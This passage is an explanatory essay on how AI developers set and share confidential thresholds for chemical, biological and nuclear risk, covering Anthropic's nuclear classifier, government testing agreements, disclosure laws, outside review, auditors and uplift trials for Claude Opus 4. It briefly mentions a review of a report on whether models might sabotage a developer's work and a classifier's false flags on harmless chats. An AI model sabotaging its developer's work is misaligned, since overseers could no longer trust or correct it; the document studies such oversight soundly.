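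In preliminary testing, the classifier labelled 96.2% of the conversations correctly. It never flagged a harmless conversation. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and let through the other 5.2%, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* pointed out.

These are good results, but nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful. In ordinary use, almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear physics is presumably a student, an engineer or someone following the news. If *h* is the share of harmful conversations in the test set, the overall error rate is 0.052 × *h*. Anthropic's overall error rate was 3.8%, so *h* is about 0.73.

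That leaves only about 80 harmless conversations in a set of 300. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 examples could still have a true error rate of nearly 4% on similar ones, at 95% confidence. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged even 1% of the rest, it would flag about ten harmless conversations for every harmful one.

Something like this happened when Anthropic began running the classifier on some real Claude traffic. During a period of heavy news about the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic identified these as harmless with a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is more convincing than the synthetic test, although Anthropic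 gives no figures for it. Anthropic itself decided which real conversations were harmless, whereas the NNSA had confirmed the labels on the synthetic prompts.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute, she called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier has nothing to protect.

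This is a strong objection to any claim that the classifier has prevented a bomb, but a weaker one to sharing the list. A private company can't easily tell whether its model could put together something sensitive from public material, because it doesn't know which facts the government considers sensitive. The NNSA does know, and had a year to look. Its findings might have settled the argument with Khlaaf, but they are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency found a real danger or took a precaution against a hypothetical one.

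Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for other developers, who could then work with the NNSA themselves. It didn't say it would share the indicator list with the Forum or anyone else. The Forum's group on nuclear and radiological threats aims to develop a common understanding of threat models and tests. The Forum says in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that it will publish the group's materials only after careful expert review, because of information and attention hazards.

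The method may not transfer well to biology. One US agency holds an unusual concentration of nuclear weapons knowledge, and governments have spent eighty years deciding which parts to classify. Expertise in dangerous biology is spread across universities, hospitals and companies in many countries, and as Lewis and colleagues observed, no clear line separates the harmful information from the useful. A health agency could still write a list for developers, but agreeing on its contents would be harder, and the resulting classifier would probably inconvenience many more legitimate scientists. The idea of a second version of a list, detailed enough to act on but vague enough to share, does seem to transfer.

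### What the institutes have agreed with developers

The US institute's formal agreements with several developers are the obvious route for sharing a list. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which the institute belongs, announced the earliest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would research with them how to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to give the companies feedback on safety, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

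By May 2026 the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These built on earlier partnerships that the two sides had renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards so its staff can see what the underlying model can do. The tests can take place in classified settings, and experts from across the government may take part.

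NIST says much less about confidential information. In the 2026 announcement it says the agreements "support information-sharing", and the provision for classified testing suggests that government experts can use secret knowledge when they examine a model. NIST doesn't explain in either announcement how the institute would protect a company's secrets, which other agencies could see them, or whether the British institute could. Neither announcement mentions capability lists. The agreements may well have clauses on all this, since a company's lawyers would probably insist on them.

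Anthropic made a related promise in version 2.2 of its policy to notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed protections stronger than ASL-2, its standard level at the time. It also expected to share evaluation details with the government if it decided not to release a model publicly. The government would therefore learn that a model might have crossed the threshold, but not necessarily what Anthropic counted as crossing it.

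A developer's list is useful even to an institute that has access to the model and can test for whatever it likes. CAISI's experts, for example, could see from the list which abilities the company had overlooked and which it had listed needlessly. Neither side can find these errors from test scores alone.

### More readers, more leaks

Every organisation that receives a list could leak it through a careless employee, a hacker or a spy. Suppose that each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year. If only the developer has the list, the chance of a leak within five years is about 5%. If all six Forum members and the British and US institutes have it, the chance rises to about 33%. The 1% is made up, but with any other figure the risk would still grow almost in proportion to the number of holders, as long as the total risk remained small.

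The fifth company to read a capability list will probably have less new to add than the first did, because its experts have read the same papers and attended the same meetings. A weapons agency is more likely to spot something that everyone in the industry has missed. A developer that wanted the most criticism for the least exposure would therefore choose a few readers with different backgrounds, starting with governments.

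It could also share less. The NNSA's list suggests that recipients can sometimes do their job with a version that leaves out the most sensitive reasoning. The Forum's reporting tiers keep the gravest threats mostly private, even from trusted networks. But a reader who sees only the safe parts can't criticise the rest.

### Competitors in the same room

Rivals who exchange plans or agree to limit what they sell can generally expect scrutiny under competition law. If six of the largest AI developers agreed that an ability needed restrictions, they might all withdraw the same feature in the same month. That could be responsible, but it could also look like collusion to a customer who wanted the feature, or to a smaller company that couldn't afford the same safeguards.

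The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, describes legal and technical arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law. The Forum's director was still asking Congress for clarity four months later, so the arrangements evidently haven't removed all doubt. A capability list is probably among the safer things to exchange, because it contains no prices, customers or launch dates. Evidence that an unreleased model has a listed ability is riskier to share, but it is also what other companies would most need to know. A developer could reduce that risk by sending the evidence to an institute, which could warn the others without identifying the company or the model.

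Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are developing an idea from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a self-regulatory organisation. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. FINRA, however, answers to a federal regulator. A body that enforces standards would be a more useful recipient for capability lists than a forum that depends on goodwill, but it would also give three dominant companies a good deal of influence over what their competitors may release.

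### Whose national security

Institutes are parts of governments, which have aims besides safety. NIST says in its 2026 announcement that the agreements will also help officials understand "the state of international AI competition". A company that gives CAISI a list of what its models may soon be able to do is therefore informing an organisation that is also interested in who is ahead in that competition.

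Events in 2026 gave developers more reasons to hesitate. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company as a result. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the nuclear classifier depended on a relationship with the same department. By late April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the feud had made cooperation between Anthropic and the government "much more complicated", although the National Security Agency was using one of Anthropic's models.

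Then, in June, the government restricted two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and lifted the controls about three weeks later. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model under pressure from the same administration, according to Fortune (2026). A company deciding whether to volunteer a list of worrying capabilities would have noticed these decisions, whatever their merits. The Forum's warning that fear of penalties discourages sharing now looks like a practical concern.

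A counterargument is that a government taken by surprise is more likely to overreact. Meserole told Congress that the latest models' hacking abilities had followed a long-standing trend and shouldn't have shocked anyone, but that policymakers knew little about the trend. If officials had seen companies' expectations for years, they might have had time to prepare something narrower than a ban on foreign users. Anthropic responded to the episode by sharing more. It said it would give federal authorities its new models before release so they could test them for weaknesses, and Fortune (2026) quotes its hope that the collaboration would lead to "systematic rules for the whole industry".

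Sharing lists across borders is even harder. Anthropic's footnote referred to safety institutes in the plural, which probably includes the British one. But if the US government can bar a company's own foreign staff from using a model, the company may wonder whether it can lawfully send British officials a list of that model's feared capabilities. This is presumably one reason Meserole mentioned export control law alongside antitrust. A foreign government that relies on US models but never sees the lists has the opposite worry, because it has to trust American companies and officials to have considered the dangers to its country as well as to their own.

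### The developers outside the circle

Only the Forum's six member companies can take part in its agreement. xAI is not a member, although it has an agreement with CAISI. Smaller developers, most companies that release open-weight models, and all Chinese developers are also not members.

For safety, this is arguably the wrong way round. The Forum's members have large security teams and could draw up decent lists without help, whereas a start-up with thirty employees may not have anyone who knows what to look for in a biology test. Developers of open-weight models need the lists most. A company that discovers a problem in a model it hosts can quickly add a safeguard, but a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so it has to know what to test for before it releases them. Meserole made the related point that when someone openly releases a distilled model, anybody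 can misuse the abilities it has copied without worrying about safeguards.

The obvious remedy is to admit more companies, and in its February update the Forum planned to pilot sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". That would help a developer like xAI much more than it would help the start-up. It would also make leaks more likely, and some of the new recipients would have weaker security than the current ones. A US company is unlikely to give a Chinese competitor a list of weapons-related abilities, and the US government might well stop one that tried.

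Most outsiders may be better off having their models tested against the lists than receiving the lists themselves. An institute that held several companies' lists could test a small developer's model and tell the developer only whether there was a problem and roughly in which area. The developer would get most of the practical benefit and have little to leak. CAISI already evaluates models before release for companies that have signed agreements, and it could extend this work to more developers if it had the staff.

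The institute doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models, because it can download the weights. It could test a Chinese model without showing the developer anything. The model would already be public by then, so the institute could warn people about it but couldn't get it withdrawn.

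## The case for public disclosure and outside review

In every arrangement described so far, the developer chooses who reads its capability list and can ignore their opinions. Some critics want outsiders to have a say even without the developer's invitation.

Advocates' best argument for disclosure is that it would let outsiders catch a company's mistakes. Suppose a list has ten abilities on it, a new model shows three of them, and staff decide that three is too few to count as significant help. If outsiders can't see the list or the test results, they can't object that one of the three matters more than the other seven, or that an eleventh is missing. Staff could make these mistakes in good faith, since people who draw up a list together tend to share the same assumptions. The company also gains from releasing a model early, and other people would bear most of the harm if the release were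 a mistake.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, just two people make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy). They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must approve it only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

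Anthropic writes in the same policy that the best system is probably one in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. So the company and its critics differ mainly over what a developer owes the public until such a system exists.

Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had misused its models for biology, and banned the accounts. Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, thinks most readers will conclude either that biological weapons are now frighteningly easy to make or that the safeguards worked. Either way, they still won't know how much the model could have helped. Panjabi wants independent evaluators to measure this by testing models before release, and doesn't think voluntary disclosures by companies are a substitute.

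### The Future of Life Institute's criticism

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared eight developers' policies with the European Union's code of practice. It quoted Anthropic's footnote about the confidential list and concluded that the company "has not included how it has defined these thresholds". It made the same complaint about OpenAI, and a similar one about Google DeepMind, which attributed its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. It found no published safety framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

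The Institute's criticism of Anthropic is mostly fair. The company had explained why it wanted a threshold for people with basic technical training, but not where "significantly help" begins or how it had decided that. The Institute also found no clear link between the thresholds and particular tests. It was slightly too generous in saying that Anthropic shared the list with selected organisations, since the footnote mentioned only a plan to do so.

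xAI came closest to publishing a number. Its limit was that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But the Future of Life Institute objected that this limit had no connection to any threat scenario or to any specific safeguard. It measures how often the model answers and not how useful the answers would be to an attacker. A company can evidently publish a precise figure and still leave readers with no idea why it matters.

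Anthropic's 2026 policy meets part of the Institute's criticism. Anthropic now promises risk reports every three to six months, which must explain how it chose the catastrophic risks to assess and report what its tests found. It still doesn't promise to explain how it chose the point at which a threshold counts as crossed, and it writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide that. The Institute found much the same thing but presents it as a gap in the policy, while Anthropic attributes it to immature science.

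### Three demands that need separating

People who call for transparency may want a company to publish more, to justify what it leaves out, or to let independent reviewers see everything. A company could do any one of these without the others.

A developer could disclose more about its capability list without publishing the list itself. It could reveal who wrote the list, what kinds of experts they consulted, how many listed abilities would trigger stronger safeguards, and when the list last changed. None of that would help an attacker decide what to pursue. The developer could also publicly commit to the contents by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of each version, a short string of characters computed from the document that would change if anyone altered a word. An auditor who later saw the list could check that it was the version in force when the developer made its decision. The developer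 would have to add some secret random text before computing the hash, because otherwise an attacker could guess likely entries and test the guesses against it. Publishing hashes would take little effort and make undisclosed changes detectable, though it wouldn't show whether the list was any good.

Asking developers to justify each redaction is a smaller demand, and Meta has already partly accepted it. But a developer can easily cite "public safety" as the reason, and readers who can't see the redacted text have no way to dispute it.

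Only a reviewer with full access can judge whether the developer is worrying about the right risks. The demand for such a reviewer also fits best with the reasons for secrecy. But if the reviewer may publish only a sentence of approval, the public learns very little.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 applies mainly to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with a very large amount of computation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, for example through expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. According to the text METR quotes, a developer's published framework must describe its thresholds for such risks.

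New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let state officials ask for a company's safety protocol with almost nothing removed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law much more closely.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the Code's safety and security chapter to comply. Companies that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show that they comply in some other way.

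| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a summary of the risk assessments for each new model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and of reports on models, where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What officials get | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, and reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | The full framework, a detailed report on each model, and reports of serious incidents |
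| What a company may remove from the public version | Material it must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Much the same as in California | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since 2 August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers following a year later |

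California also requires a company to describe each redaction and explain it as far as the reason for redacting allows. The company must keep the unredacted text for five years, presumably so that an investigator could ask for it, but state officials don't automatically receive it. The incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. This exemption protects much of what a company tells the state in confidence.

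California and the EU rely on different readers to spot a weak threshold. In California, officials see largely the same framework as the public, so the law depends on journalists, researchers and rivals to notice problems. The EU relies mainly on the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which receives the framework without redactions and has a legal duty to protect trade secrets. The public may get only a summary. EU officials are therefore better placed than California's to judge a cut-off, although the EU public is less able to challenge it.

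Neither approach clearly covers a capability list. A company can probably comply with California's law by describing its approach to thresholds in general terms. If it keeps the list in a separate internal document, withholding the list is not a redaction, because the law never required the company to publish that document. The company wouldn't have to tell readers that the list exists. California also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but a company could revise a separate list without changing the framework. The AI Office can request further documents, so it could ask for a list if it knew there was one. Anthropic's footnote was useful because it revealed that a list existed, but the company has since removed it.

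Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document people usually discuss, may not be the one that matters legally. Anthropic notes that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, and that the company addresses the specific definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Those frameworks are the place to start when checking whether the company has broken California law.

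The Code goes further than California on outside testing. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require it to use any. Signatories to the Code must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked early and can't find anyone suitable.

The EU duties may also miss specialised biological models, even though the Act itself emphasises biosecurity. In *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025), the law firm CMS relays a concern that the Commission's guidelines focus on models that generate language, images and the like.

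### What regulators still can't see

The EU has had its rules for more than a year. In October 2026 the research organisation GovAI published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by specialists in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. It found that the current requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office.

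Officials struggle to compare one company's evaluations with another's because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. This weakens the demand that reviewers should see everything. If one company reports uplift over the tools of 2021 and another over a world without generative AI, an official could read both reports in full and still not know which model was more dangerous. GovAI therefore recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift, which would probably help the AI Office more than additional unredacted text.

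Evaluations have also concentrated on the version of a model that ordinary customers use. Developers run *trusted access* programmes, which give vetted users, such as biologists, a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's planned protections, for example, include exemptions for trusted users. These programmes are a sensible answer to the complaint that safeguards obstruct vaccine research. But tests showing that the public version refuses dangerous requests don't measure the risk from the less restricted one. That risk depends on how well the company checks its users and what it does when one of them behaves oddly. GovAI found that trusted access gets less consistent attention, and made evaluating it one of its five priorities.

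The third problem is that officials have limited information about how companies monitor biological risks, who hears about a worrying result, and what the company does next. GovAI wants companies to tie each capability threshold to a named response and to set up processes for escalating problems and reporting incidents after release. Naming the response would help even if the exact threshold stayed secret, because officials could ask whether the safeguard tied to that threshold was in place and, if not, why.

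Companies could adopt many of these ideas immediately, since they are ways of meeting duties that the Code states in general terms. Others depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules on what it may redact from its risk reports and who may see the redacted material. The rules are voluntary because they apply to these reports, and they are stricter than the law in some respects but oddly narrow in one.

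Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting the public version of a report, and says there may be others: to obey the law or a contract, to protect intellectual property, to protect public safety, and to protect personal privacy. Since July 2026 it has had to acknowledge each redaction. It also aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many of the justifications will be "very high-level". It says its previous report already met this standard.

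The same update narrowed access inside Anthropic. Before July, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to see the full report. Now the company must show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is important to its assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. That is reasonable for weapons-related material, and 200 employees is still a large number of people who could object.

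An outside review is compulsory only when a report meets two conditions. First, it must cover a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has helped to double the pace of progress. Second, the public version must be so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's officers, its board or the Trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy.

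That rule includes neither of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If a model could stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist but couldn't do the work of Anthropic's own researchers, the company could redact its entire analysis of the biological danger, and the policy wouldn't oblige it to show the redacted text to anyone outside. This seems hard to justify, because biology is where the company has the strongest reason to redact and so where readers most need somebody to check. Anthropic could have included its novel-weapons threshold, which covers events as bad as COVID-19 or worse, even if it wanted to save a demanding and experimental process for the models it considers most dangerous overall.

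Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of all or part of any report, with the result either public or private. The Trust must approve the reviewer. The trustees could therefore request a review of the biological sections, but a member of the public who reads a heavily redacted page can't require one.

The rules for the review itself are good. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. It may redact the report that reviewers receive only where the law requires it or to preserve its legal rights, and it expressly won't withhold something from them just because it is sensitive or might leak. This gives reviewers more access than the Frontier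 Model Forum's guidance on the gravest threats would.

Reviewers are also fairly free to comment in public. They can criticise the report and the company's conduct, including its conduct during the review, as long as they don't disclose confidential information such as trade secrets, national security matters or a model's size. Anthropic asks them to state whether the redactions strike a fair balance between its interests and society's, and whether any redacted passage is material to their disagreements with the report. A reviewer could therefore say that they think a conclusion is wrong because of something in a redacted passage. Readers couldn't check the reason, but they would know that an informed person disagreed.

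Outside review still has three limits. First, reviewers see the report, which might not include a capability list that Anthropic keeps in another document, although the company expects to spend some time answering their questions. Second, Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers, so possibly nobody outside the company would read the whole argument. Third, the review comes late. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive has approved it and the public may already be using the models. The company hopes to move the review earlier.

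Anthropic calls this an experiment because it has no well-established organisations or procedures to rely on. METR tried something similar in 2025, when it reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on whether the company's models might sabotage its work. The review provided useful experience of reading a developer's sensitive material and publishing an opinion on it. But sabotage raises few of the information hazards that weapons do, so the review was a fairly easy test of whether the process would work for biology.

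### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have promised a different kind of outside check. On 29 September 2026, their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for each company to have internal controls for risks including biosecurity and chemical threats, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee them all. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have CBRN thresholds, did not sign.

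In December, the White House announced that the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

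Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, identified a larger gap in the accord (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). It doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was now assessing, or agree a scope so narrow that a favourable report meant very little. Desai's firm sells this sort of service and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but her objection is a good one, and anyone can check it against the accord, which is two pages long.

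Access to sensitive material is just as unsettled. Desai argues that an evaluator needs enough evidence to reach a conclusion and the freedom to report bad news, but the published commitments don't entitle the auditors to either. They also don't mention capability lists, unredacted risk reports or security clearances. An auditor without a clearance couldn't read classified material, even if the company cooperated fully. The contracts may cover some of this, and a company could give its auditor the rights that Anthropic gives its external reviewers.

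Even an auditor with complete access might not examine the threshold, because the auditor's job is only to assess whether the controls work. If a company's process is meant to add safeguards when a model shows four listed abilities, the auditor can confirm that it does so without considering whether the cut-off should have been two. Panjabi also complains that the accord leaves companies largely responsible for deciding when a risk is serious enough to act on. To meet the critics' main concern, the companies would have to ask their auditors for an opinion on the cut-off itself.

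### Who could do the reviewing

Few organisations can judge whether a list of biological capabilities is sensible, and those that can have often worked for both AI companies and governments. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, helped xAI build the benchmark behind its one-in-twenty limit. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the EU's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, after an earlier contract with the US government's testing centre. Its partners in the EU work include Nemesys Insights, which helped run Amazon's CBRN trial; SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework; and GovAI, which has now criticised how the EU rules operate.

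This overlap isn't evidence of anything improper. Somebody who has tested models for both a company and a regulator probably understands the subject better than a newcomer, and government contracts make a group less dependent on the industry. But the overlap means a strict ban on past connections would exclude many of the best reviewers, so disclosure is more practical. Desai wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start work and to document how they manage conflicts, which would let readers discount an opinion if they saw reason to.

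A government tester avoids the commercial conflict of interest but can have a political one. The US centre that signed the testing agreements with developers is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that its staff, who belong to an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised concerns about their independence. A company that had quarrelled with the administration might wonder whether a finding against its model was purely technical, and the public might wonder the same about a finding in favour of a company the administration liked.

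Officials can be secretive about their own standards too. In August 2026 the White House took OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others through a framework for evaluating AI models, then declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). If the framework contains details that would help an attacker, the government could publish the rest and explain what it left out, as California requires of companies. If the whole framework stays confidential, officials could check a company's confidential cut-off against it, but outsiders would be no better able to judge whether either was set at the right level.

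## Can tests show that a model has crossed the threshold?

The choice between judgement and fixed numbers depends largely on whether tests can show where a model's help becomes significant. If they can, a company can set a figure and keep to it, but if they can only show that one model is more worrying than another, somebody still has to decide where the line falls. Developers and outside researchers have now run enough tests, nearly all in biology, to give a partial answer.

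### What each kind of test measures

The cheapest tests are question-and-answer benchmarks, which ask a model a fixed set of questions and mark its answers against a key. They are quick to repeat and test every model in the same way. But they measure what the model knows, while a threshold concerns what a person could do with the model's help.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* shows that models were mostly below expert level on the public biology benchmarks in early 2023 and soon approached perfect scores on most of them. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the harder tests, stayed useful for longer, but by 2025 the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it. Once every new model outscores the experts, evaluators can't use the expert score to tell a dangerous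 model from one that is merely knowledgeable.

Two benchmarks that seem to measure the same skill can also give conflicting results. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on a different troubleshooting test, below the experts' 54%. Two companies that had each chosen a different one of these tests as their cut-off would have reached opposite conclusions.

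In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days questioning a model to see how much dangerous help they can get. They can follow up a surprising answer, which a benchmark can't do, and judge whether a plausible reply would work. However, red-teaming usually has no comparison group, and specialists know what to ask and notice mistakes that would mislead a beginner. Gupta and colleagues accept that red-teaming can prove a dangerous ability exists, but not that the model gives systematic help to non-experts.

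Most thresholds describe how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and only human uplift trials measure this. Anthropic argues that the trials should compare the model with the internet, because that is the easiest alternative for somebody without the model. The trials are slow and expensive, and most stop at a written plan. Even a good plan might fail in the laboratory, and a paid volunteer may give up sooner than a determined attacker.

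Few companies had run human uplift trials by July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that month and credited only Anthropic with one. The comparison presumably covered only more recent models, because OpenAI had run a trial on GPT-4 in early 2024. That trial, with 50 experts and 50 students, found small gains that were not statistically significant. RAND had earlier assigned 15 teams to plan attacks with or without a model from the summer of 2023, and also found no significant difference. These results were reassuring about the models of the time, but small studies of weak models provide little evidence of where a threshold lies.

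### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the more capable Claude Opus 4 together. Sonnet 4 kept the standard ASL-2 protections, while Opus 4 became the first model to get ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had.

In the system card, a report published alongside the two models, Anthropic distinguishes *rule-out* tests from *rule-in* tests. A model that does badly enough on a rule-out test is safely below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed it, which takes consistent success on harder tasks and usually a human trial. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. A company with many rule-out tests and few rule-in tests will eventually have a model that does too well to be ruled out but hasn't been shown to cross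 the threshold, which is roughly what happened.

The results for Opus 4 pointed in several directions:

- On 33 questions about biological weapons, it did better than experts on 17. The level of concern was 27, and two earlier Claude models had scored 18.
- On the Virology Capabilities Test it beat the average expert score of 22.1%, which Anthropic had set as the threshold. But the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already done so, and Anthropic regarded the test as saturated.
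- On two long computer-based virology tasks, scores below 50% would have ruled out the threshold and scores above 80% would have counted towards having crossed it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
- Red-teamers from the consultancy Deloitte reported substantially increased risk in some areas, along with critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

No formula combines these results into a verdict. Opus 4 would have passed by a wider margin than its predecessors if the knowledge questions had been the official cut-off, but it would have failed if the cut-off had been the first virology task.

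The decision was also narrower than the term "CBRN" suggests. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis from the British and American institutes. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the NNSA, which gave it only high-level results. It withheld some of its biological thresholds and scores as too sensitive to publish, but gave its outside testers the complete assessment.

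### One trial, two ways to read it

The uplift trial is the most useful part of the system card because Anthropic published both the scores and the cut-offs. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

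The control group averaged 25% (± 13), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Anthropic reported uplift as the ratio of the score with the model to the score without it, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had suggested that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that a ratio of at least 5, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk.

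Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was therefore inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic added the protections anyway because the ratio was too close to the limit of 2.8. The difference between the scores, however, was 38 percentage points, which is over the 25-point limit that Raman and colleagues proposed for the quality of a plan.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Gain in points | Over a ratio of 2.8? | At least 25 points? |
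|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 17 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 38 | No | Yes |
| Imaginary model giving perfect plans | 100% | 4.00 | 75 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the control group scored 25%, so even a flawless model could only have multiplied the score by four, and no result could have reached the upper cut-off's ratio of 5. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the scores, 0.8 was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. On that reading, the trial could have shown that Opus 4 was acceptable or left the matter open, but it could not have put the model in the range of significant additional risk. Anthropic derived the figures from an analysis of real attacks, where very few people would succeed unaided and a fivefold increase is quite possible. It called written trials much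 weaker proxies for the real world, and kept a similar limit to be conservative. But a cut-off that makes sense for real attacks can be impossible to reach when a company applies it to rubric scores.

The ratio also depends on how well the control group does. Had the control group averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of almost 2.9, over the limit of 2.8. In a group of ten, chance differences in who takes part could easily move the average by three points. If the ± figures describe the spread of individual scores in groups of about nine, one standard error either way gives a ratio between about 2.1 and 3.0. If they are standard errors of the averages, the range is about 1.4 to 4.4. In either case, the trial couldn't distinguish 2.53 from 2.8.

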